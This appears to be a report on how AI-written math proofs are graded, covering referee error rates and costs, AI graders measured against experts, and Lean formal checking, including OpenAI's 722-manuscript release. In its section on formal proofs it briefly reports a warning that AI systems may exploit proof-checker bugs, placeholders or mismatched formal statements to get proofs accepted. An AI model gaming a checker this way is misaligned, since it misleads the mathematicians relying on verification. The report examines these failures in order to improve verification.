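Suppose a system produces valid proofs for 40% of a large collection of problems, and organisers test it on ten drawn at random. If they graded every proof perfectly, the pass rate would have a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6/10), or 15.5 percentage points. With one referee per proof and the original error rates, the average pass rate would be 48%, with a standard error of 15.8 points, only 0.3 points more than with perfect grading.

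With 30 readings, the organisers could assign three referees to each of ten problems or one referee to each of thirty. The standard error is 15.7 points for the ten-problem test, where the referees decide by majority vote, and 9.1 points for the thirty-problem test.

More problems do not remove the bias, however. A single referee with these error rates will report a pass rate of about 48% instead of 40%, whether there are thirty problems or three thousand. Organisers who knew the error rates could correct for this with

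true rate = (observed rate − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2),

which turns 48% back into 40%. To estimate the error rates, they could mix in some proofs with known fatal errors and some that experts have already verified. The correction also magnifies the random error, raising the standard error of the thirty-problem test to 13.0 points. For the ten-problem test, the corresponding figure is 18.1, so using more problems is still better.

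New problems also take a lot of work to produce. In *First Proof, Second Proof*, Gilbert describes helping to write problems for the Second Batch. The contributors prepared around 20 questions, but only ten went into the formal benchmark. Each question needed a written solution to an unpublished problem, tests on several models and a referee to check the human proof. An organiser with only ten such problems may reasonably put the remaining effort into grading them well.

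The right balance also depends on who will use the results. A university deciding whether to pay for a system needs a good estimate of its pass rate, so it benefits from a test with more problems. A mathematician who wants to cite one proof needs to know that it is correct, and the system's average on thirty other problems is little help.

### What the grading costs

QEDBench's 48 evaluators spent more than 1,000 hours on more than 1,300 proofs, or about 45 minutes per proof. If two people read each proof, each reading averaged a little over 20 minutes.

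A report on a research proof took more than ten times as long as a reading in QEDBench. Thirty referees working two eight-hour days put in 480 hours, which is about 12 hours for each of the Second Batch's 39 submissions, or between four and six hours per report. This estimate includes discussion and writing, but not the referees' travel or the editors' work, which continued until June 8.

The organisers underestimated the work of checking, even for the ungraded First Batch. Moskowitz reports that some correct solutions in the Second Batch were so strange or clunky that a mathematician needed hours to decipher them. Such a proof may take more work to grade than a hopeless one, because a referee can stop at a fatal error but has to follow a valid argument to the end.

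Referees' time now costs far more than generating the proofs. In the Third Batch, First Proof again brought together thirty referees for two days, this time to grade 45 submissions, which comes to nearly 11 referee-hours per submission. GPT-6 Astra produced its ten solutions for $36, or $3.60 each. At an illustrative rate of $100 an hour, grading one solution would cost over $1,000, about 300 times as much as generating it. Siege left five problems blank, which would have saved around 50 hours of expert reading at the average rate, although weak submissions may take less time than average.

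First Proof gave each referee modest research funding. Zhao and colleagues paid their panel by the hour, whatever the verdict, at rates based on professional pay where each person lived. Hourly pay suits this work because a fixed fee per proof would reward a referee for skimming, but it makes the total cost hard to predict when nobody knows how long a proof will take to check.

Recruitment faces obstacles besides money. Mathematicians usually review papers without pay as a service to their field, but benchmark results can be valuable to AI companies. Gilbert recalls that, for this reason, the contributors to the Second Batch debated whether people who supply problems should be paid. They also worried about abuse on social media and about lending their names to the companies' publicity. First Proof kept the referees' names secret and allowed no photographers at the Harvard meeting. The secrecy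 may have made recruitment easier, but readers can't check how well a panel's expertise matched its problem.

### Extra referees for difficult cases

Organisers can save time by sending only some proofs to an additional referee. The Second Batch editors did this with submissions that looked intricate.

A proof's intricacy is an imperfect guide to how much a third referee will add. Submissions 1B and 1C had similar solutions, but 1B had three referees and 1C had two. All five referees recommended minor revisions, mainly because of missing citations. A short proof can be harder to judge than a long one if the whole argument depends on a single cited theorem. It might work better to assign the third referee based on how much of the proof depends on claims that few people are qualified to check.

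QEDBench adds a third referee only when the first two disagree. With pass-or-fail verdicts, this gives the same results as a majority of three, because a third referee cannot change the majority once the first two agree. Under the original error rates, two referees disagree on about 32% of flawed proofs and 18% of valid ones. The average proof therefore needs between 2.2 and 2.3 readings instead of three, or about a quarter fewer.

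On a finer scale, organisers also have to decide which disagreements matter. QEDBench allows scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 1, and counts 0.9 or more as a pass. A proof that gets 0.9 from one reviewer and 1 from another passes either way. Reviewers who give 0.75 and 0.9 are nearly as close, but they disagree about whether the proof passes, so if there is only time for one more reading, it should go to their proof.

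First Proof could combine the two methods with little extra effort because it had three referees for each problem at the meeting. If a submission began with two, a third specialist was already there.

The rule for adding referees has to be fixed in advance and apply to passes as well as failures. If a developer asks a second referee only when the first fails the proof, and accepts a pass from either, the chance of accepting a flawed proof rises from 20% to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 36%. This happens even if both referees judge honestly, because the proof gets two chances to pass.

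When a wrong acceptance would be especially harmful, organisers can instead seek another opinion after every pass. One referee reads the proof, a second reads it only if the first passes it, and a third only if both do. This accepts the same proofs as a panel of three who must all pass the proof, but most flawed proofs need only one reading. For 100 submissions of which 40 are valid, the total is about 183 readings instead of 300.

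The drawback of strict unanimity is that one mistaken objection is enough to reject a valid proof. Before rejecting a proof, the organisers could ask another specialist to check the reported error. That is usually much quicker than reading the whole proof, and it would save many of the 27% of valid proofs that are otherwise lost.

If organisers call a third referee only when the first two disagree, they will not catch an error that both miss. This happens for 4% of flawed proofs when the referees are independent, and for 11.1% when they share the blind spot described above. Organisers could look for these cases by sending a random sample of the proofs that both referees passed to a specialist from outside the original panel. If the specialist found fatal errors in several of them, the organisers would know that they needed different referees rather than more of the same kind.

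## Expert verdicts against AI graders and formal proof checkers

Specialists don't have time to check every proof this carefully, so developers and organisers have tried to automate some of the checking. An *AI grader*, a language model that grades proofs in place of a referee, can grade any proof but makes mistakes. A *formal proof* is written in a language such as Lean and checked by a program that almost never makes mistakes, but the theorem the program checks may not be the one the author claims.

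### What agreement with experts can prove

To test an AI grader, researchers collect proofs that experts have graded and measure how often the AI gives the same verdict. Raw agreement can mislead, as it does between referees. If 90 of 100 proofs are wrong, a grader that rejects everything agrees with the experts 90% of the time but never finds a valid proof. The share of valid proofs that the grader accepts and the share of invalid ones that it rejects are more useful measures.

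The experts' verdicts are also sometimes wrong. If they are wrong on 5% of proofs, about the rate estimated earlier for contest judges, a perfect AI grader would agree with them 95% of the time. A grader that made independent mistakes on 5% of proofs would agree 90.5% of the time, and one that repeated all the experts' mistakes would agree every time, scoring higher than the perfect grader. High agreement is good evidence that an AI grader could replace one of these experts without changing the results much, but it can't show that the grader is more accurate than they are.

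For *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) reread the proofs in Hard2Verify, a set of 200 AI-written solutions that mathematicians with PhD-level training had marked step by step. Of the 42 solutions that counted as valid under the original marks, they changed five to invalid, and a human expert confirmed the changes. Before the correction, a perfect AI grader would have seemed to reject 12% of valid proofs.

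One of the five concerned a rectangle divided into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner. The solution wrongly claimed that every cut must run all the way across the large rectangle. If you cut a square in half horizontally and then split only the lower half vertically, the vertical cut stops in the middle of the square, where only two pieces have a corner. The rest of the proof depended on the false claim, which the original markers had accepted.

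### University and contest proofs

*QEDBench* compared seven AI graders with human experts on university-level proofs by five systems. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score given by Claude Opus 4.5 was up to 0.18 higher than the experts' average. The gap reached 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.30 for Qwen 2.5 Max and 0.36 for Llama 4 Maverick.

Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%. Even if the model passed every proof the experts passed, it also passed about 70% of the proofs they failed.

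A grader with a low average bias can still be inaccurate, because it could score half the proofs 0.3 too high and the other half 0.3 too low. Two of the AI graders, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro, may also have had an advantage because they helped prepare the marking schemes. All of these models are now old, so the exact figures matter less than the direction of the error.

Ma and colleagues studied how much an AI grader's accuracy depends on the material it receives. Their dataset, ProofBench, has 435 AI-written solutions to 145 contest problems. Five experts scored the solutions from 0 to 7. For the 41% of solutions scored by more than one expert, the scores were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time. The table shows how well OpenAI's o3 graded these proofs.

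| Material given to o3 | Average error, in points | Average bias | Within one point of the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution and marking scheme | 0.96 | −0.01 | 76.5% |
| Marking scheme only | 1.07 | −0.38 | 72.8% |
| Reference solution only | 1.33 | +0.48 | 65.3% |
| Neither | 1.68 | +0.92 | 49.5% |

Their best grader, ProofGrader, gives a strong model both documents and combines the scores from several runs. Its average error is 0.93 points, so the extra runs helped much less than the documents did. Neither document exists for an open research problem, so the last row is the closest guide to how well an AI grader would score a proof of one. The experts also used the AI-written marking schemes, which probably raised their agreement with the AI graders.

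An imprecise grader can still help choose among proofs. When ProofGrader chose one of 16 attempts at each problem, the chosen proofs averaged 4.14 points. Choosing by the experts' scores would have averaged 4.62, and choosing with an AI grader that only marked proofs right or wrong averaged 2.48.

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models as graders on 888 AI-written proofs of undergraduate and doctoral-exam problems. Experts marked each proof to the end instead of stopping at the first error, because the first error is often not the one that invalidates the proof. They separated fatal errors from recoverable ones, such as a slip in notation. The AI graders had to give a verdict and explain it, and another model compared their explanations with the experts'. That model's comparisons matched human ones 96.7% of the time.

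| AI grader | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

For about a quarter of its correct rejections, GPT-5.5 gave an explanation that didn't match the experts'. A referee who checks the AI's objection and finds it mistaken may pass the proof, even though it contains a different fatal error.

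If 40 of 100 submissions were valid, as in the earlier examples, GPT-5.5 would pass about 48, a third of them wrongly. Claude Opus 4.8 would pass about 76, half of them wrongly. Kong and colleagues selected plausible proofs on which another model's verdicts varied, so all of these graders would probably do better on an ordinary sample.

A model that writes proofs well may still grade them poorly. Claude Opus 4.8 came second at writing proofs for the undergraduate problems but rejected a smaller share of invalid proofs than any of the other 10 graders tested.

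### Filtering research proofs for experts

In Nie and colleagues' design, the AI grader only filters out bad proofs, and experts still read every proof that passes. Rejecting a valid proof could lose a discovery, while passing a bad one wastes some of the experts' time. The researchers therefore limit the share of valid proofs that the filter may reject, and try to reject as many invalid ones as possible within that limit.

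Their software, OSVerify, works in three steps:

1. A model looks for possible errors in the whole solution, then in each half and each quarter, with the full text always available.
2. A second set of calls considers each proposed error separately and labels it not real, minor or substantial. The software repeats this 16 times for each error.
3. The software rejects the solution if the share of "substantial" labels for any one error reaches a chosen threshold.

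Checking a specific objection should be easier than finding one. On research proofs, the same model separated substantial errors from harmless ones much better than it separated valid proofs from invalid ones. However, a stronger AI model supplied the reference labels for the individual errors, so this comparison is less reliable than one based entirely on expert judgments.

The research test used 94 solutions to the 20 problems in First Proof's first two batches. People had classed 35 as valid and 59 as invalid. Nie and colleagues chose fairly weak models as graders, to imitate a future in which the problems are too hard for the grader to solve. The simplest alternative to OSVerify, *voting*, asks the model for a verdict on the whole proof 16 times and rejects the proof if enough verdicts are negative. With at most 5% of valid proofs wrongly rejected, one of these models rejected 35.9% of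 the invalid proofs by voting and 58.0% with OSVerify. Training the model to judge proposed errors raised the OSVerify figure to 62.3%.

If a share p of the submissions is valid, and the filter rejects a share R of the invalid ones and F of the valid ones, the number of proofs that experts have to read for each valid one they find is

1 + (1 − p)(1 − R) / (p(1 − F)).

Suppose one submission in ten is valid and the filter wrongly rejects 5% of the valid ones. Without a filter, experts read 10 proofs for each valid one. Voting reduces this to 7.1, OSVerify to 5.0 and the trained version to 4.6. These reductions are worthwhile, but most of the proofs that reach the experts are still invalid.

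The estimate is also a little optimistic because Nie and colleagues chose each threshold using the same proofs on which they measured the results. With only 35 valid proofs, a 5% limit on wrong rejections allows one. In a stricter test on contest problems, they set the threshold on one group of proofs and applied it to another. OSVerify then rejected 45 of 58 invalid proofs and 2 of 50 valid ones.

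### How large a gap the filter forgives

The results also depend on what counts as a substantial gap, which Nie and colleagues define differently for contest and research proofs. For the contest proofs in Hard2Verify, a gap is substantial if the solution omits a nontrivial argument that the result needs, even if the final answer is right and the strategy is clear. For the research proofs in First Proof, the same gap is minor if the solution states the missing claim and gives a coherent way to prove it, as long as there is no verified reason why that approach would fail. The gap is still minor if a reader could not easily supply the missing argument.

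In the USAMO problem discussed earlier, a submission might state the lemma that a polynomial with two neighbouring coefficients equal to zero cannot have roots that are all real and different. Its only justification might be a citation of Rolle's theorem, which guarantees that a polynomial's derivative is zero somewhere between any two of its roots. A contest grader could call the missing argument substantial, but it would count as minor under the research rule.

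The looser rule suits a filter, since research papers often leave out steps and an expert will read the proof anyway. But it is looser than the test in the Second Batch, which counted a repair as minor only if the referee would trust it without seeing it. Submission 8A, which depended on an unproved claim that the referees thought was probably true, might pass the filter although the editors rejected it. The test set includes 38 solutions from the four teams in the Second Batch. If their labels follow the editors' decisions, the filter may have passed some "invalid" proofs because its instructions allowed the gap, rather than because it failed to detect one.

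The two standards also lead to different judgments of published work. Nie and colleagues ran OSVerify, with much stronger models, on 11 OpenAI preprints that each claimed to solve a central problem. Experts confirmed that it found mathematical mistakes in all 11, but the main conclusions held after corrections. A referee who required a correct text would have failed every paper, while one who cared only about the main result could have passed them all. The software also found a mistake in a paper on the Manin constant, a quantity in number theory, that people and 12 rounds of AI review had missed. Nie and colleagues don't report how many false alarms the experts had to read to confirm these mistakes.

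### Grading at the Ramanujan Challenge

A group at the Technion in Haifa ran the Ramanujan Challenge in July and August 2026. Its ten problems concerned formulas for constants such as π. The organisers had unpublished proofs for eight, and the other two were open conjectures. Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) report in *Ramanujan Challenge Results* that they received 228 submissions, with 4,802 pages of proofs and over a million lines of code.

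In the AI process built to help with grading, software first runs the code and records any failures. One AI agent then summarises the written proof and lists its problems, while another does the same for the code without seeing the proof. The next step compares the two summaries, and a grader uses all of this material to rate the proof and the code as correct, partial or seriously flawed.

Three of the smaller current models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, graded 137 submissions to the eight solved problems, with and without this process. The table combines their results.

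| Compared with the human verdict | Proofs, AI alone | Proofs, full process | Code, AI alone | Code, full process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 66.2% | 63.3% | 54.2% | 63.3% |
| AI stricter | 13.9% | 18.0% | 8.3% | 10.8% |
| AI more lenient | 20.0% | 18.7% | 37.5% | 25.8% |
| AI wrongly said "correct" | 7.1% | 4.9% | 23.6% | 11.7% |

The process clearly helped the AI graders with code, where without it they did no better than answering "partial" every time. For written proofs, it mostly made them stricter, and kappa fell from 0.50 to 0.46.

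The last row gives shares of all verdicts, which makes the errors look rarer than they are. Among written proofs that the human reviewer did not consider correct, the AI graders passed about 12% on their own and 8% with the full process. They marked down 28.4% of the correct proofs on their own and 35.8% with the full process. A filter that used the full process to keep only submissions graded "correct" would have discarded more than a third of the correct ones, far above any limit Nie and colleagues tested.

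The human verdicts are a weak standard for comparison because only one person judged each part of a submission, and the reviewers of the written proofs had help from AI summaries and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Some of the agreement could therefore come from reviewers following an AI's suggestions. The experts still evaluated each proof in full and used the summaries as a second check.

### What a formal proof settles

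Lean's checking program, its *kernel*, accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from definitions, earlier results or stated assumptions called *axioms*. Neither fatigue nor fluent writing affects its result. It would reject a proof that n² + n is even for every whole number n if the proof used the false step "because n is even" or checked only ten examples.

But the kernel checks only the statement that somebody wrote in Lean. For example, the claim that n − (n + 1) is never negative is false, because the difference is always −1. If the author declares n to be a natural number, however, Lean's subtraction stops at zero, so the formal statement is true and the kernel accepts a proof of it. The proof has no faulty step, but it proves something other than what a reader would expect. *From Solvers to Research* points out that a translation into formal language can change the meaning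 of the original and still compile, and even have a proof.

Authors can also leave steps out. Lean lets them write the placeholder "sorry" in place of a proof, or add a claim as an axiom. Software can detect both. In the Ramanujan Challenge, reviewers accepted none of the code from submissions whose Lean files contained such placeholders or added assumptions. They accepted only 58% of the code from the other Lean submissions. On one of the open conjectures, the reviewers found one complete and correct formal proof among four Lean submissions. Two of the others never stated the theorem, and one proved only part of it.

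A complete formal proof leaves much less work for people. Someone has to read the theorem's statement, the definitions behind it and the list of axioms, but can skip the proof. This is harder for some theorems than others. Stating a theorem about n² + n takes only basic arithmetic, while a theorem about an unfamiliar geometric object may need pages of new definitions, and a mistake in any of them could change the claim.

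The kernel itself can have bugs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, mentions a recent one and warns that AI systems may exploit weaknesses to get a proof accepted. It also describes tests that people should run on AI-written Lean code before trusting it.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers by an internal model, covering 372 of the about 4,000 problems the model was given. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and said it had solved special cases of another 27%.

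About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, which leaves around 400 without any. At the Second Batch's average of 12 referee-hours per submission, reading those 400 would take about 4,800 hours, or ten meetings like the one at Harvard. The real figure is probably higher, since research papers can be far longer than the Second Batch's limit of 12 pages.

OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code. An attempt to formalize the faulty argument would have failed at the wrong sign, which a human reader can easily miss in a long calculation. Leech and colleagues add that 14 other proofs needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this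 level.

The withdrawals also show that an error in one paper can undermine others in the same release. The release's solution to Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions, depends on two other new papers in the release. A referee who checked only the main paper could miss an error in the other two that leaves the theorem unproved.

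A paper's Lean code may not prove its main theorem. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that 42% of the results had a complete Lean certificate, but that nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, quoted Xena's finding that of 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 (13%) had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, and some of the code covered only intermediate results.

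One example is a paper that claims to prove Lech's conjecture in full, an algebra problem open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is only one of the paper's corollaries. According to Xena, the corollary is an achievement in itself, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the title would probably assume that Lean had checked the proof of the whole conjecture.

Other formal statements are easy to confirm. The model proved that the Riemann zeta function, which describes how the prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The paper is 199 pages, but the formal statement of the theorem takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's existing definition of the function. A specialist can compare those nine lines with the claim in minutes, whereas refereeing the paper might take months.

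Formal checking is also becoming easier to get. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) explains how mathematicians can verify their own papers with the help of a leading AI model. If many authors do this, referees will spend less time on proofs and more on statements and definitions.

In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome a large, coordinated effort to formalize mathematics but warn that a rushed one would probably do lasting damage. Their concern is reasonable, because a badly chosen definition affects every later theorem that uses it, and the proof checker's kernel will not detect the problem.

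### Novelty, clarity and credit

A formal proof doesn't show whether the result is new, since the kernel would accept a proof of a theorem that a system had taken from an old paper. It also doesn't show whether the argument is clear or well organised, which is why Mathlib relies on human reviewers as well.

OpenAI seems to recognise this. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the company consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study, and promises better citations and exposition in future releases. The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* reports that an earlier group of ten results also came with Lean certificates. By then, mathematicians had already warned in the Leiden Declaration that AI companies were using published research without consent and threatening proper attribution. Lean certificates address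 doubts about correctness, but not those complaints.

### Which errors each check catches

Experts, AI graders and formal proof checkers tend to agree on the clearest cases. In the Ramanujan Challenge, reviewers judged 49% of written proofs correct when the accompanying Lean code had no placeholders or added assumptions, and 11% when it had either.

Reviewers still did not accept half of the written proofs that came with seemingly complete Lean code. Some of the code may have proved too little, but a system may also repair an argument in Lean and leave the mistake in the written proof. Conversely, experts accepted the first correct solutions to three of the eight questions, although these had no Lean formalisation.

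The Second Batch's failures suggest how to divide the work of grading. A full formal proof would have exposed 5C's misquoted theorem, because the system could not have derived the stronger version its proof needed from the published result. Lean would also have blocked 4C's invented theorem. If either system had added its false citation as an axiom, the proof would have compiled, but the axiom would have appeared in a list that a referee could read in a minute.

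By contrast, a formal version of Submission 10D could have been correct in every line, even though it used an invented definition. An AI grader might notice the wrong definition if it searched the literature, but it could also accept the definition because the submission confidently cites a source for it.

AI graders are most useful for checking long proofs that haven't been formalized, where they can point an expert to a particular line. They are worse at judging how serious a gap is, partly because experts themselves disagree about that. Even an unreliable grader can save time if most of its objections are real, but checking mostly false objections could take longer than reading the proof.
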